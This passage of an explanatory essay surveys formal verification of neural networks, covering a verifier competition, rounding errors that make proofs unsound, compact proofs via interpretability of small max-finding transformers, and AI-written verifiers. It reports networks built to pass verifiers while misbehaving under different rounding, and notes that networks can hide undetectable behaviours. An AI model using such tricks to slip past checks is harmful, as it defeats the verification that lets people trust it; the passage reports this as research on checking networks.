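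When a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can sometimes cover every situation the network is meant to handle. Another group of tests in the competition checks whether a safety condition holds throughout a controller's range of operation. These controllers have two to six inputs and up to about 4,000 weights. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. An image with 3,072 pixel values has far too many possible combinations for this approach. Most of those combinations look like noise, so a proof for every possible image would also need a way to specify which images matter.

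### Proofs about numbers the machine does not use

Most verifiers prove facts about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the computers that run the network round their results. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. The exact answer is 1, but a computer working from left to right in the standard 64-bit floating-point format can return 0. A proof that the answer is 1 is correct for exact arithmetic but does not apply to that computer.

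Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact result. The rounded result on another machine may still lie outside those bounds. Szász and colleagues built networks to behave differently depending on rounding. One recognised 98.11 per cent of handwritten digits at one level of precision and 0.11 per cent at another. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed this kind of fault.

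In an ordinary network, the differences are usually tiny and matter only when the output is very close to the limit. They still complicate the competition. If a verifier returns an input that breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers award it the points but do not count the input as evidence against another verifier that reported a proof.

Szász and colleagues point out that interval arithmetic gives reliable bounds for a real machine if it uses the machine's precision and rounding rules and adds in the same order. But many services change the order depending on how many users they are serving, so they would first need something like the fixed-order routines that Thinking Machines wrote. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that allowing for rounding need not make verification harder in principle, since the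 problem remains in NP for linear limits on the outputs. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) shows that for some more complicated properties, which refer to individual bits of the output, verification belongs with problems that computer scientists believe to be harder still.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

A verifier works through a network's calculations without needing to know what they are for. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether knowing their purpose would shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a different seed, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible lists, few enough to run them all. On average, the networks got 99.92 per cent right.

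Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism in one network and confirmed that the others used it too. The network gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies the numbers it attends to into its answer. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight in attention by about 3.4, and its position in the list hardly matters. In the list 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 therefore gets only slightly more attention than the three 49s combined (3.4 parts to 3), so a small error elsewhere could change the answer.

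This mechanism makes it possible to check far fewer lists. The answer depends mainly on the largest number, the last number (where the network makes its prediction) and any number that competes with the largest. Gross and colleagues proved that considering only lists with at most three different numbers gives a valid bound. There are fewer than 90,000 such combinations. Other proofs used more of the mechanism and needed still less calculation.

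| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Consider only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees get weaker because the explanation leaves out small activations in each network that have no apparent pattern. These do little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way, and these worst cases add up from one part of the network to the next. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. ARC's mechanistic estimates avoid this obstacle because they don't come with a guarantee.

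The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee can also be used to test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this test because a vague or inaccurate explanation will not support a short proof with a strong guarantee. By this standard, the account of attention and copying is good but incomplete.

Finding a compact explanation can be as hard as finding a proof. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output. An obvious method is to remove parts one at a time until removing any other part would change the output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example where this method stops too early. Three parts remain, and removing any one of them changes the output, but removing the second and third together does not, so the smallest circuit has one part. To be sure of finding it, a researcher might have to try every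 combination of parts, and 40 parts have about a trillion combinations. Even checking that one circuit matches the network on every input is itself a verification problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable, even in simple layered networks.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can have hidden behaviours that no efficient inspection will find, even with access to every weight.

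### What AI-written proofs could change

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of hard theorems, so they might also be able to prove that networks work. They can at least reduce the labour. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to write a verifier, vibecheck, in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers marked none of its answers incorrect.

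Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a mathematical argument, but they are poorly suited to networks. According to *Vehicle* (2024), they work best when a proof can deal separately with meaningful parts, which networks lack. At that time, the largest network that anyone had verified entirely within a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons. Daggitt (2026) warns that even writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash the software. It is more practical to have a specialised verifier do the calculations about the network and use the proof assistant for the rest of the system.

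NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out much better results. An AI system that worked out a large network's mechanism might be able to turn that mechanism into a short proof, as Gross and colleagues did for a small network. But some true statements may have no short proof. If a network's accuracy depends on thousands of small effects with no pattern, a proof may have to deal with each one separately, however good the prover is.

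Reducing the labour of proof would help most where people already have an exact statement to prove. They have one for finding the largest of four numbers, and the original table could provide one for the collision-avoidance networks. When a mathematician asks an AI system to prove a theorem, the mathematician supplies the statement, and the proof assistant confirms that the proof establishes it. People have no exact statement of "recognises pedestrians" to supply. An AI system could write a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, perhaps a very long one, and prove that a network satisfies it. People would then have to test the definition on photographs to find out whether it matched what they meant by a pedestrian.
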